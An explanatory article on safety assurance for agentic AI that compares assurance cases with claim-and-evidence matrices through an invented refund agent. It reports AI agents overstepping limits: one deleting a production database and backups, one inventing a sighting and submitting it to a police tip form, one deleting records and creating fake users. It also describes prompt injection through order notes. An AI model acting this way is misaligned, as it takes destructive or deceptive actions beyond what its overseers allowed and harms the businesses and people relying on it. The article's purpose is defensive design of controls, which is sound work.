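# Safety assurance for agentic AI systems: assurance cases and claim-and-evidence matrices compared

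## What an assurance document must show, and its two main forms

Safety assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in use. An agentic AI system is an AI model together with the tools, permissions, memory and controls that let it pursue a goal through a series of actions, so assurance has to cover what the system does as well as what it writes. Whoever approves such a system usually works from a document, which tends to take one of two forms. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. A claim-and-evidence matrix is a table that lists each claim or control objective with the questions to ask and the evidence to supply, usually without a written argument connecting them. The assessor is the person or body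 that reads either document and judges whether the evidence supports the claims.

Both forms require a claim. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) starts from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim" has been or will be achieved. Assurance therefore applies only to a stated property of an agent, not to the agent in general.

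### Why a model's test scores are not enough

A language model on its own returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software called scaffolding. Stroud, of the British assurance consultancy Adelard, lists planning, memory, tool access, feedback and guardrails among the usual layers. A test score describes how the model answered a set of questions, but not which accounts the finished agent can reach or what happens when one action in a task depends on an earlier mistake.

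One of Stroud's examples is an account published in April 2026 by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS. According to Crane, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call to another piece of software. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is Crane's own account, and he puts much of the blame on two vendors. If his account is roughly right, the model would probably have passed a test of whether it could state its rules, but nothing outside the model stopped one call from erasing both the data and the backups.

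*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the point more generally. AI systems typically combine models with ordinary software, hardware and human operators, and the harm they can do depends on where people use them. The paper criticises recent work on safety cases for the most capable models because it examines a model's capabilities in isolation from any particular deployment. Model evaluations remain the main evidence for one branch of the paper's own argument, but that branch is part of a larger argument about the whole system.

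As an invented example, a retailer uses a refund agent that runs on a vendor's language model. The agent reads customer messages and order records, issues refunds of up to $200 on its own, and escalates the rest to a person. It handles 20,000 tasks a month. The retailer's main claim is that fewer than 1 task in 10,000 ends in a refund the agent had no authority to issue. At that volume, this means an average of fewer than two such refunds a month.

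Suppose the vendor reports that the model answers 99% of questions about refund policy correctly. A 1% error rate across 20,000 tasks a month would mean 200 tasks with a wrong answer, a hundred times what the claim allows. Errors also accumulate across steps. An agent that takes ten steps per task, and gets each one right 99.9% of the time independently of the others, makes at least one error in about 1% of tasks. But some errors are harmless, such as escalating an order the agent could have refunded, and a check in the payment system may block others. The score therefore does not give the rate of unauthorised refunds, or even a reliable upper or lower bound on it.

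### The basic terms

A *claim* is a statement about the system that can be true or false and that the evidence has to support. The refund agent's main claim qualifies because someone could count the refunds and find it false, whereas "the agent is trustworthy" is too vague. Every claim also has *operating conditions*, which are the tasks, users, tools, permissions and environment it covers. For the refund agent, these include the $200 limit, so the retailer would need to make the claim again if it raised the limit to $500.

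*Evidence* is recorded material that bears on a claim, such as a log showing every refund beside its order. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that is under review, requires evidence to be objective, demonstrable and repeatable. A developer's recollection that the tests went well would meet none of these criteria. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. "Reviewers picked these refunds at random, so the error rate among them is a fair estimate of the rate among all refunds" is a short but complete argument.

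The next three terms are used mostly in matrices. A *control objective* is the result a safeguard must achieve, stated without prescribing how. For example, "no refund above $200 goes out without a person's approval" lets the retailer put the check in the payment system or in a manager's queue. A *challenge question* is one an assessor asks to find out whether the safeguard achieves that result, such as "What happens if a customer writes that a manager has already approved a $900 refund?" The *minimum evidence threshold* is the least evidence, in kind, amount and independence, on which an assessor may accept a claim. For the refund agent, it might be 30,000 test tasks without an unauthorised refund, with the results scored by people from outside the development team.

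A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would make a claim false or break the link between the evidence and the claim. Suppose the payment system checks each payment separately. Two $150 refunds on the same order would then both go through, and a test showing that the system rejects a single $300 refund would no longer support the conclusion that the limit holds for an order. An assurance case written using Assurance 2.0, a recent method that Stroud describes, includes such objections, and each can have its own supporting or refuting argument.

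### Safety cases in hazardous industries

The safety case comes from industries in which one accident can kill many people. After the fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, the UK nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965 (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). In 1972, a committee under Lord Robens reviewed British health and safety law and argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the method open.

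Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, illustrates the difference with two British rules from the 1960s. Under a regulation on power presses, no one could use a press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and what kind of fence was adequate. Safety cases extend the second approach. The operator analyses what could go wrong and describes the controls, and an independent regulator challenges the analysis. In the regimes Wilkinson describes, once the regulator accepts a safety case, it is an offence to run the site in any way that departs from it.

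Several industries adopted safety cases in response to accidents. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, an inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that the first was a safety case for every offshore installation. British railways adopted safety cases after rail accidents, and high-rise residential buildings followed after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The UK Ministry of Defence also uses safety cases. Its Defence Standard 00-56 describes a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment.

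It is harder to say whether safety cases prevent accidents. Rushby notes that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of the new rules, but this before-and-after comparison has no control group. Wilkinson says that people also credited the prescriptive power-press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, and suspects that active inspectors were a large part of the reason. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they appear sound, without conclusive evidence. They also note that the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

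### Toulmin and the two notations

Early safety cases were long narratives about a design. In the late 1970s the UK was considering an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and the engineers preparing the safety case had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an explicit argument to show how the evidence met the safety goals. This helped less than they had hoped because authors still wrote the argument as continuous prose. Three researchers who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 had to annotate and cross-reference them to find the reasoning, and complained that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader".

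During the 1990s some engineers turned to a model of how people argue in practice, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin had set out in the 1950s. In this model, data support a claim, and a warrant is the general reason why they support it. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier gives the strength of the conclusion, and a rebuttal names the exceptions. For example, if a sample of the refund agent's work contains no bad refunds, the sample is the data and "bad refunds are rare" is the claim. The warrant is that a random sample resembles the whole, and its backing is statistical theory. The qualifier is "very probably", and one rebuttal is "unless the sample left out weekends".

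Rushby regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate. In formal logic, one can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing anything about the subject. Toulmin, who had ethics and aesthetics in mind, gave up this separation between logic and subject matter. Rushby would keep as much of classical logic as possible, but he concedes that safety arguments are inductive. Their premises can strongly support the conclusion but cannot prove it, and there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong such an argument is, so assessors have to use their judgement.

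Two notations for drawing these arguments came out of this period. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and is now the more common, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Its current definition is in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A rectangle, or goal, contains a claim. A parallelogram, or strategy, describes how the claims beneath support the one above. A circle, or solution, refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, justifications and assumptions. The writer of the argument deliberately leaves assumptions unsupported. One example in the standard is a strategy that argues from the elimination of all hazards. Attached to it is the assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified", which a sceptical reader would challenge.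 The standard also states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), comes from Adelard. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, gave an early account of the method behind it, which grew out of European and British nuclear research. They distinguish deterministic arguments (such as a formal proof), probabilistic ones (such as reliability testing) and qualitative ones (such as compliance with a quality standard). They also allow the conclusion of one argument to serve as evidence in the next, so a hierarchy of smaller cases can support a short top-level case. The two notations differ visually mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis, in that CAE users tend to explain at length why each step holds, whereas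 GSN users rely more on the diagram.

### Matrices in audit and certification

The matrix has a history in auditing. Auditors who examine a company's internal controls need to know what each control is for before they can say whether it works, and they commonly record this in a table with a row for each control. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of controls over financial reporting, describes a control objective as "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls".

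Several rules in that standard apply well to agents. The PCAOB separates deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. If the refund agent's payment check applies the limit to each payment when the retailer meant it to cover a whole order, the design is deficient, even if the check runs reliably. If the check is designed correctly but an engineer switched it off during maintenance, the deficiency is in operation. The auditor must also have evidence that controls worked for a sufficient period, and must test a selected control directly, because an absence of detected errors in the accounts does not show that the control works. Similarly, the refund agent might go a month without making a bad refund only because nobody tried to get one.

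Certification bodies use a similar form when they publish lists of objectives for a type of product. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby points out that standards and guidelines generally specify only the evidence. The committee presumably had an argument for the items it chose, but did not write it down. This works well enough for products that resemble earlier ones, because a long record of safe use stands in for the missing argument. Agents that issue refunds or edit databases have no comparable record, so a matrix for them relies on reasoning that nobody has yet tested against experience.

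### The refund claim in both forms

As a row in a matrix, the refund agent's main claim could look like this:

| Control objective | Challenge question | Evidence required | Minimum evidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 task in 10,000 ends in a refund the agent had no authority to issue | Can a customer message or a faulty order record lead the agent to pay a refund it should have refused or escalated? | Payment-system settings, with results of direct tests on them; results of complete test tasks | 30,000 test tasks with no unauthorised refund; scorers from outside the development team |

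The same claim as a three-step argument:

1. The payment system rejects any refund above $200 that lacks a person's approval, as its settings and direct tests on it show. That leaves refunds of $200 or less to account for.
2. The agent completed 30,000 test tasks, and independent scorers found no unauthorised refund. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, so clean a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The rate on tasks like these is therefore below 1 in 10,000, with about 95% confidence.
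3. The test used the same model version, tools and permissions as the live agent, and the testers drew the messages and orders at random from real ones. The rate in the test therefore carries over to live work, and the main claim holds in the stated operating conditions.

The row and the argument use nearly the same evidence. The row is quicker to use, since the retailer can see what to collect and the assessor can see what is missing. But it doesn't explain why the test needs 30,000 tasks when 3,000 would be cheaper, or why a test in May should predict refunds in June. The argument gives a reason for each, and an assessor can challenge both reasons. Step 3 looks weakest. Customers may discover wording that gets them refunds, and a sample of older messages would contain few examples of it. The vendor may also switch to a newer version of the model. Either change would invalidate step 3, but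 the row would still look complete.

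## Defining the system, its permissions and the claims

The argument for the refund agent depended on the tests using the same model version, tools and permissions as the live agent. Checking that assumption requires a written record of what the live agent consists of and what it may do.

### Boundary, permissions and operating conditions

The description starts with a *system boundary*. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, pictures this as a border on a large causal diagram. The parts of the world inside the border, usually those the designer controls, count as the system, and everything else is the environment. If the border is too tight, it leaves out things the designer is responsible for, and the safety argument omits the risks from those things. A border that is too wide makes the designer answer for risks they can't control.

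The system boundary needs to include more than the language model. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* also counts the objective, prompts, memory, data, tools, credentials and connected agents as parts of the system, because changing any of them can alter the risk even if the model stays the same. For the refund agent, the payment check and the managers who approve large refunds also belong inside the boundary, since the safety claims rely on both. Customers and banks are outside. The model is harder to place because the retailer chooses which version to use but has no say in how the vendor trains it. One reasonable solution is to put the model inside the boundary and record the vendor's training as an assumption.

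The retailer then lists every tool, what the agent can do with it, and what holds the agent to that:

| Tool | What the agent can do | Limit | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message inbox | Read and answer messages | The customer whose case is open | Inbox software |
| Order database | Read order records | That customer's orders, read-only | Database credentials |
| Payment system | Issue refunds to the bank account on file | $200 in total per order | Payment check |
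| Approval queue | Send a case to a manager with a summary | The manager decides | Payment check, which needs the manager's code |

The last column matters because putting a rule in a prompt doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave as its developers want. Solicitors Journal points out that language models interpret instructions and do not execute them as fixed rules. Even an agent that follows its rules can do something its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident disclosed by the AI developer Anthropic, whose model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On a page about an unsolved killing, the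 model made up a sighting and submitted it through a police tip form. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached an investigator.

The retailer lists what the agent can do and gives it no credentials for anything else, because a list of prohibitions would allow any action its author forgot to include.

The next step is to define the operating conditions, which safety engineers often call the *operational design domain*. For the refund agent, these might be English-language messages about the retailer's own orders, about 20,000 tasks a month, one named model version and the permissions in the table. Dishonest messages also belong in the operating conditions, because some customers will lie to get money and the agent will deal with them in its ordinary work. According to Long, safety arguments usually cover harm from intended use and leave out adversarial use, but that convention doesn't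 suit a refund agent. The retailer could still leave out an attacker who has stolen an engineer's password, provided another security document covers that.

### Finding hazards from capabilities

Once the permissions are written down, the retailer can look for hazards using the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the framework, which divides an agentic system into components, design and capabilities. The components are the language model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how agents connect to one another, what access each has and how people monitor them. The paper describes 13 capabilities, which are actions the system can take on its own, such as making payments, running code or changing files. Khoo, Foo and Lee prefer to analyse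 capabilities rather than tools because many different tools can search the web, while one connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can both read and change code.

A team describes each risk by combining one of these elements with a way of failing and the harm that would follow. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may break. Some combinations make no sense, and the authors suggest keeping only risks that research or a real case supports. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and adds controls where both scores reach the organisation's thresholds. In the paper's example of a web research agent, 38 risks apply. Ten reach the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and together they require 17 controls.

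GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework* distinguishes baseline risks, which come with any agent, from capability risks, which come with particular capabilities. One baseline risk for the refund agent is that vague instructions lead it to guess at the returns policy. Its capabilities include making payments and handling data, and the framework's draft risk register lists several risks under these:

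- The agent makes a payment outside its authority.
- Payment credentials leak.
- Customer data reaches the wrong person.
- A file or record contains text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*.

The retailer might score unauthorised payments 3 for impact, because the payment check caps the loss on each order, and 4 for likelihood, because customers have an obvious motive. Under the example's thresholds, that risk needs controls. The controls the paper recommends include letting the agent propose a transaction while a separate controller executes it.

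The method is quick to learn, and it makes teams consider parts of the system they might have skipped. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated it empirically, so it is not known whether it finds more hazards than an experienced engineer would without it. The draft register also needs checking before use. It has 46 numbered risks, but one worked example puts the number that apply at 48, and some controls seem to be listed beside the wrong risk.

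### Duty-holders and precise claims

Each hazard needs a duty-holder, a party responsible for keeping it under control. Assigning that responsibility is difficult when one company supplies the model and another connects it to payments. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with platforms on which businesses build their own agents, where the platform company can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

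The law does not yet settle who is liable for what an AI agent does. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers. An opinion piece on Crooked Timber, *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026), proposes that the person who gave the instruction and the company that made the software each be liable for the full loss when nobody can tell which was at fault.

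An assurance document has to assign each duty, before any loss occurs, to someone who can carry it out. The retailer's payments team can maintain the $200 limit. The customer service manager can make sure staff read a case before approving it. The vendor can give notice before it changes the model, but only a contract will oblige it to. Some guidelines, including Safer Agentic AI, name such roles.

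The retailer's main claim is that fewer than 1 task in 10,000 ends in a refund the agent had no authority to issue. The retailer can now make this claim more precise by defining an unauthorised refund, so that two people counting from the same log get the same number. The definition could be any refund that exceeds what the customer paid, falls outside the returns period, or takes the total refunded on an order above $200 without a manager's approval.

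"Task" needs a definition too. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 customer cases in a month, with five messages in each, and issues three unauthorised refunds. Counting each case as a task gives a rate of 1.5 in 10,000, which misses the target, while counting each message gives 0.3 in 10,000, which easily meets it. The retailer should define a task as a case before it sees any results.

### Adding permission to change bank details

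Suppose customers keep asking the agent to change the bank account that receives their refunds, and the retailer lets it edit that field. The boundary now has to include the customer account database, and the table of tools gets a new row.

The list of capabilities stays the same because Khoo and colleagues put reading and updating data under one capability, "File & Data Management", and the agent already reads order records. A team that only compared the old and new lists would conclude that nothing had changed, so it has to review the individual risks again. The new permission makes it possible for the agent to overwrite or delete data without authorisation, a risk that read-only access had ruled out.

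The more serious hazard is theft. Someone who has broken into a customer's email account asks the agent to change the bank details, then requests a refund on a genuine order. The order qualifies and the amount is under $200, so the agent has authority to pay the refund, which goes to the thief. The main claim would still be true however often this happened.

The retailer therefore needs another claim, such as *no change of bank details takes effect until the customer confirms it in a call to a phone number that was on file before the request*. A single counterexample would make this claim false. Engineers can test it by submitting changes without a confirmation and checking that the database rejects them. They should also check that the agent can't edit the phone number, because otherwise a thief could have the number changed before requesting new bank details. The team that runs the account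 database is the natural duty-holder. The tests of the old agent included no changes of bank details, so they can't support the new claim. The added permission is also a reason to reassess the rest of the document.

### Why evidence about the model does not transfer

A retailer cannot assume that the vendor's safety tests cover any of this, because the vendor ran them under other operating conditions. For example, the vendor may have asked the model to help with fraud and recorded how often it refused. The refund agent may never receive such a request, but it could find an instruction in the notes field of an order and act on it with the retailer's credentials. Khoo and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than their underlying models.

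Staufer and colleagues argue that a valid test has to reflect which tools the agent has and how much it does on its own, but the model's developer often knows neither. They warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

Tests of the model are still useful as a warning. If the vendor found that the model often follows instructions hidden in documents, the retailer should expect the same of the agent unless another control prevents it. A good result is less informative because it applies only to the conditions tested.

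Published evidence about agents themselves is scarce. Staufer and colleagues compiled the index by using AI research tools to find 95 candidates and then screening them, with a cutoff date of 31 December 2025. Each agent had to do most of a task without help, break a broad goal into steps, make changes in its environment and cope with loosely described tasks. It also had to be prominent, which meant having heavy search traffic, a large following on GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several safety and transparency initiatives. It had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. Thirty agents passed: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

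Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a developer's report on a system's tests and limits. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies gives the number as two, but the main findings list all four.) The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

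These counts cover only what developers publish, and some developers may have run tests they kept private. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. The index also excludes agents built for a single domain, so the refund agent would not have qualified. Still, a retailer that chose one of the 30 indexed agents would usually have to ask the developer for safety evidence or produce its own.

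### Whether anyone can draw a boundary around a capable agent

All these steps assume that someone can say what the system is, where it will operate and what it is for. Long, a doctoral student among safety assurance researchers at the University of York, thinks this is much harder for highly capable AI. He argues that when engineers apply their usual methods to such a system, they immediately run into unsolved scientific problems, so it is unclear how to use the methods or whether they work. He identifies these as the problems of *agent foundations*, the theory of what an agent is and how it reasons.

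The essay *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* introduces part of that theory. Embedded agency concerns agents that are part of the environment they reason about, whereas classical accounts of rational agency keep the two separate. Its author is unconvinced that anyone can give strong safety assurances about a system not designed for formal verification.

Agents already in use give some support to Long's worry. An agent that can write and run code can give itself new tools, so the boundary drawn around the system may soon be wrong. A browser agent may open almost any page on the web, so nobody can list its operating conditions in much detail. Intended use is also unclear. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to perform tasks on web pages, and that description covers submitting a police tip.

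A retailer could reply that its refund agent raises none of these problems, because it can take only the few actions in the table. Brooker (2026) makes an engineering version of this argument on his blog, recommending a "deterministic, strong, box around an agent", meaning rules that ordinary software applies from outside, so that no prompt, context or memory can bypass them. If the payment system will not pay more than $200 on an order without a manager's code, that limit holds whether the model is accurate, confused or manipulated by a thief, and people can check it without a theory of agency.

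Crooked Timber calls such constraints naive, arguing that the point of giving a program a task is for it to get around obstacles, and that it will treat the constraints as more obstacles. The criticism is fair for rules in a prompt and for software limits with gaps. It is less convincing for a payment system that rejects the transaction, as long as the agent has no other way to pay. The piece proposes removing abilities such as logging in and making payments, which is the strictest form of the narrow-permissions reply.

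The reply is weaker when harm comes from a combination of permitted actions. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) points out that people authorise tasks, while software grants permission for single operations, and the damage shows up in the outcome. In one of Huang's cases, a coding agent from Replit spent eight days building a product on a contacts database. On the ninth day it deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake users. According to Huang, each step was plausible by itself and none triggered a hard stop.

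The refund agent could fail in the same way if the retailer let it change bank details without the phone call. A thief with access to 40 email accounts could redirect 40 refunds of $180, or $7,200 in total, without any operation exceeding its limit. A daily cap on refunds to newly changed accounts would reduce the loss, but someone would have to foresee the pattern to set one.

A limit on amounts also cannot distinguish a deserved $150 refund from an undeserved one. Telling them apart depends on the model's judgement, so the retailer needs test results as well as settings. Larger refunds need a manager's code, but the manager decides partly from a summary the agent wrote, and a misleading summary could lead the manager to enter the code. The retailer can address this by showing managers the original order and messages. If the retailer gave the agent a web browser or let it run code, that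 one permission would cover more outcomes than anyone could list, and Long's questions would apply to the refund agent too.

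## Writing a claim-and-evidence matrix

The retailer now has a table of tools and limits, a list of hazards and two precise claims about its refund agent. To turn these into a claim-and-evidence matrix, it has to decide what each row contains, who is responsible for it and what would count as a satisfactory answer. Several organisations have published rows, or parts of rows, that it can borrow.

### The Safer Agentic AI guidelines

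The fullest example written for agents comes from *Guidelines For Agentic AI Safety Volume 1* (2024), by a working group led by Nell Watson, a technology ethicist, and Ali Hessami, a systems engineer who specialises in risk and safety. Watson, Hessami and colleagues describe the group as 25 experts and the text as a work in progress.

The group began with influences on safety and wrote requirements later. A *driver* keeps an agent aligned and safe, and an *inhibitor* pushes it towards unsafe behaviour. Hessami and Watson's May 2024 outline, *Safer Agentic AI Foundations*, gave these factors relative weights and ranked goal alignment as the most important driver. The weights are the judgement of a group of experts. They can help a team decide which rows to write first, but agents have too short a history for anyone to check them against accident records.

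The matrix in the guidelines has five columns: the goal, the safety requirement that serves it, whether the requirement is mandatory or recommended, the duty-holder, and the evidence required. Because the guidelines are voluntary, an organisation breaks no law by skipping a mandatory requirement, but it can't then say it follows the guidelines.

The goal-alignment entry has three mandatory requirements and six items of evidence. The project describes goal alignment as a match between an agent's operational goals and human values, which is too broad for a retailer to test directly. Suppose the retailer scores its refund agent on how quickly it closes complaints. Paying a refund is often the quickest way to close one, so this target would conflict with the refund policy. The retailer could require that no target reward the agent for paying a refund the policy forbids. To support that, it might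 provide the agent's current instructions, its scoring formula, and results from test cases in which paying would close the complaint fastest but the policy forbids it.

Of these three items of evidence for one requirement, the instructions and the formula show what the retailer intended, and the test cases show what the agent does. When an entry has more items of evidence than requirements, as the guidelines' entry does, the writer should record which item supports which requirement. Otherwise an assessor could tick off all six items without noticing that one requirement has no supporting evidence.

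The project has grown since 2024. *Safer Agentic AI*, a 2026 book by Watson and Hessami, expands on the guidelines and covers nine drivers and seven inhibitors. The drivers are goal alignment, value alignment, safe operations, epistemic hygiene (keeping the agent's information accurate), transparency, goal termination (ending tasks and retiring systems properly), security, contextual understanding and responsible governance. Some of these, such as goal alignment and transparency, have their own chapters, as do deceptive and power-seeking AI, conflict between agents, "psychosecurity" and superintelligence strategy. Watson and Hessami organise the book by subject, for senior professionals, so the guidelines are a better starting point for someone who needs rows to fill in. The guidelines' licence lets people share them with credit but not distribute an altered version, so a company would need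 permission to publish its own adaptation.

### What other schemes supply

The guidelines have no column for challenge questions. A scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, is stronger on this point. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and a companion questionnaire turns them into questions that a supplier answers with yes, no or not applicable. The retailer could send the questionnaire to its language model vendor and compare the answers with those of a rival vendor. But the answers alone show only what each supplier is willing to say about itself.

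AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, separates mandatory requirements from optional ones. It goes further on testing by requiring certified agents to repeat technical tests at least every quarter. Frequent retesting suits systems whose models and prompts change often, though a certificate covers the agent only as it was when tested.

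Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a looser approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework first appeared in January 2026 and was updated on 20 May (version 1.5) and again on 5 June. Its four parts cover assessing and bounding risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the May version added case studies of how organisations had handled multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept what a machine tells them. Managers who read the refund agent's summaries before approving large refunds are at risk of this bias.

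To turn guidance of this kind into a matrix, someone has to divide it into rows. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI assessment tools, attempted this in *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which lists 18 risks and 94 controls. Those numbers depend on how the company divided the recommendations, so a buyer who hears that an agent "meets all 94 controls" should also ask how the rows are worded.

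Two research proposals supply other parts of a matrix row. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) breaks a control into parts precise enough for software to apply. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) attaches a pass mark to each risk and combines the results into a single result.

| Scheme | What it supplies | What the retailer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
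| Watson and colleagues' guidelines | Goals, requirements, duty-holders and types of evidence | Challenge questions; how much evidence is enough |
| CSA's matrix and questionnaire | Control objectives with a question for each | Questions that can't be answered "yes"; how much evidence is enough |
| AIUC-1 | Mandatory and optional requirements; repeated tests | Challenge questions; pass marks for its own claims |
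| IMDA's framework | Risks to consider and measures to take | The rows themselves, with evidence and pass marks |
| Koch's method | Exact conditions for a control, with an owner and a record | Challenge questions; how much evidence is enough |
| Lupo and colleagues' TAIP | Objectives, risks and tests, with pass marks | Challenge questions; proof that each test would detect a broken control |

None of these schemes puts a control objective, a challenge question and a minimum amount of evidence in one row. The retailer can take its objectives and duty-holders from one scheme and its minimum evidence requirements from another, but it will have to write most of the challenge questions itself.

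### Deciding what software can enforce

Some control objectives describe a rule that software can apply before every action, while others need a person's judgement, often after the event. The evidence required in each row should depend on the type of objective, because a rule in the payment system can be tested directly, but judgements have to be sampled and reviewed.

Koch starts from the observation that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI in an organisation, were not written as instructions for software. An organisation can satisfy such a standard while its agent runs without any meaningful controls. His method takes an objective from a standard or policy and rewrites it as seven items. For the refund agent's $200 limit, they would be:

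- **Who acts:** the refund agent.
- **Action:** issuing a refund.
- **What the action affects:** the retailer's money, through the payment system.
- **Condition:** all refunds on the order, including this one, total $200 or less, or a manager has entered a code.
- **Decision:** pay if the condition holds, and otherwise reject.
- **Evidence:** a log entry with the order, the running total, the decision and any code.
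- **Owner:** the payments team.

The fourth item requires the writer to state that the limit covers the whole order, which a policy saying "refunds are limited to $200" would not specify.

The next step is to judge whether software should enforce the rule while the agent is running. By Koch's six criteria, a rule is a strong candidate if the harm has to be stopped before the agent acts, the software can see the information it needs in time, the rule is precise, it requires little social or ethical judgement, mistakes are hard to undo, and the outcome leaves a clear record. The $200 limit does well on all six. A rule that the agent should refund broken goods only if they arrived broken does badly, because the payment system can't inspect a customer's plate, and a photograph might show one that broke last year.

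Koch uses the example of a procurement agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. Two of its rules are easy to enforce: only approved vendors may receive orders, and a person must approve any purchase above €5,000. Limiting the agent to the systems it needs scores slightly lower and belongs partly in the design, through the credentials the agent receives. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. A fixed rule for fairness would leave out most of what people mean by it.

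Koch acknowledges that the method has not been tested on real agents. The six criteria also mix feasibility, such as whether the software can see the necessary information, with urgency, such as whether a mistake can be reversed. A rule against sending a customer two copies of the same email would score low on urgency, but an engineer might need only ten minutes to enforce it. The retailer would do better to assess feasibility and urgency separately and enforce any rule that is clear and easy to implement.

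Run-time checks also vary in reliability. The payment check compares two numbers, but many guardrails for agents use another model to judge whether an action looks harmful. Koch cites an experiment, ToolSafe, in which checks at each step reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, which still leaves about a third of them. A row that relies on such a guardrail needs to give the rates at which the guardrail misses harmful actions and blocks harmless ones, not just state that it exists.

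### Asking a useful challenge question

A challenge question is useful only if some possible answer would count against the control. Questions about the same limit can differ a great deal in this respect:

- **Existence:** "Is there a limit on refunds?"
- **Design:** "Does the limit apply to each payment or to the whole order?"
- **Operation:** "Which refunds did the check reject last month?"
- **Bypass:** "By what sequence of requests could an order receive more than $200 without a manager's code?"
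- **Change:** "What could someone alter that would disable the check without the payments team noticing?"

The payments team can honestly answer "yes" to the existence question even if the check wrongly looks at each payment separately. The design question would expose that fault if the person answering knows how the software works. The operation question produces records that an assessor can inspect, although a month without rejections could mean that nobody asked for too much or that the check was off.

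The bypass question asks directly for a defeater. It assumes that a way round the control exists, so the payments team has to look for one. "There isn't one" is an acceptable answer only if the team can say what it tried. However, the answer depends on the respondent's imagination, and two suppliers' answers are hard to compare. A yes-or-no questionnaire is better for screening a dozen vendors in a week. The bypass question is worth an afternoon for the few rows where a failure would be most serious.

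The full row for the refund limit could look like this, with a weak version beside a stronger one:

| Column | Entry that invites "yes" | Entry that seeks a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Refunds follow company policy | The agent pays only refunds it has authority to pay |
| Control objective | A refund limit is in place | Refunds on one order never total more than $200 without a manager's code |
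| Status | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Duty-holder | The business | The head of the payments team |
| Operating conditions | Customer service | The current release of the payment system; every route through which the agent can pay |
| Challenge question | Is there a $200 limit on refunds? | By what sequence of requests could one order receive more than $200 without a manager's code? |
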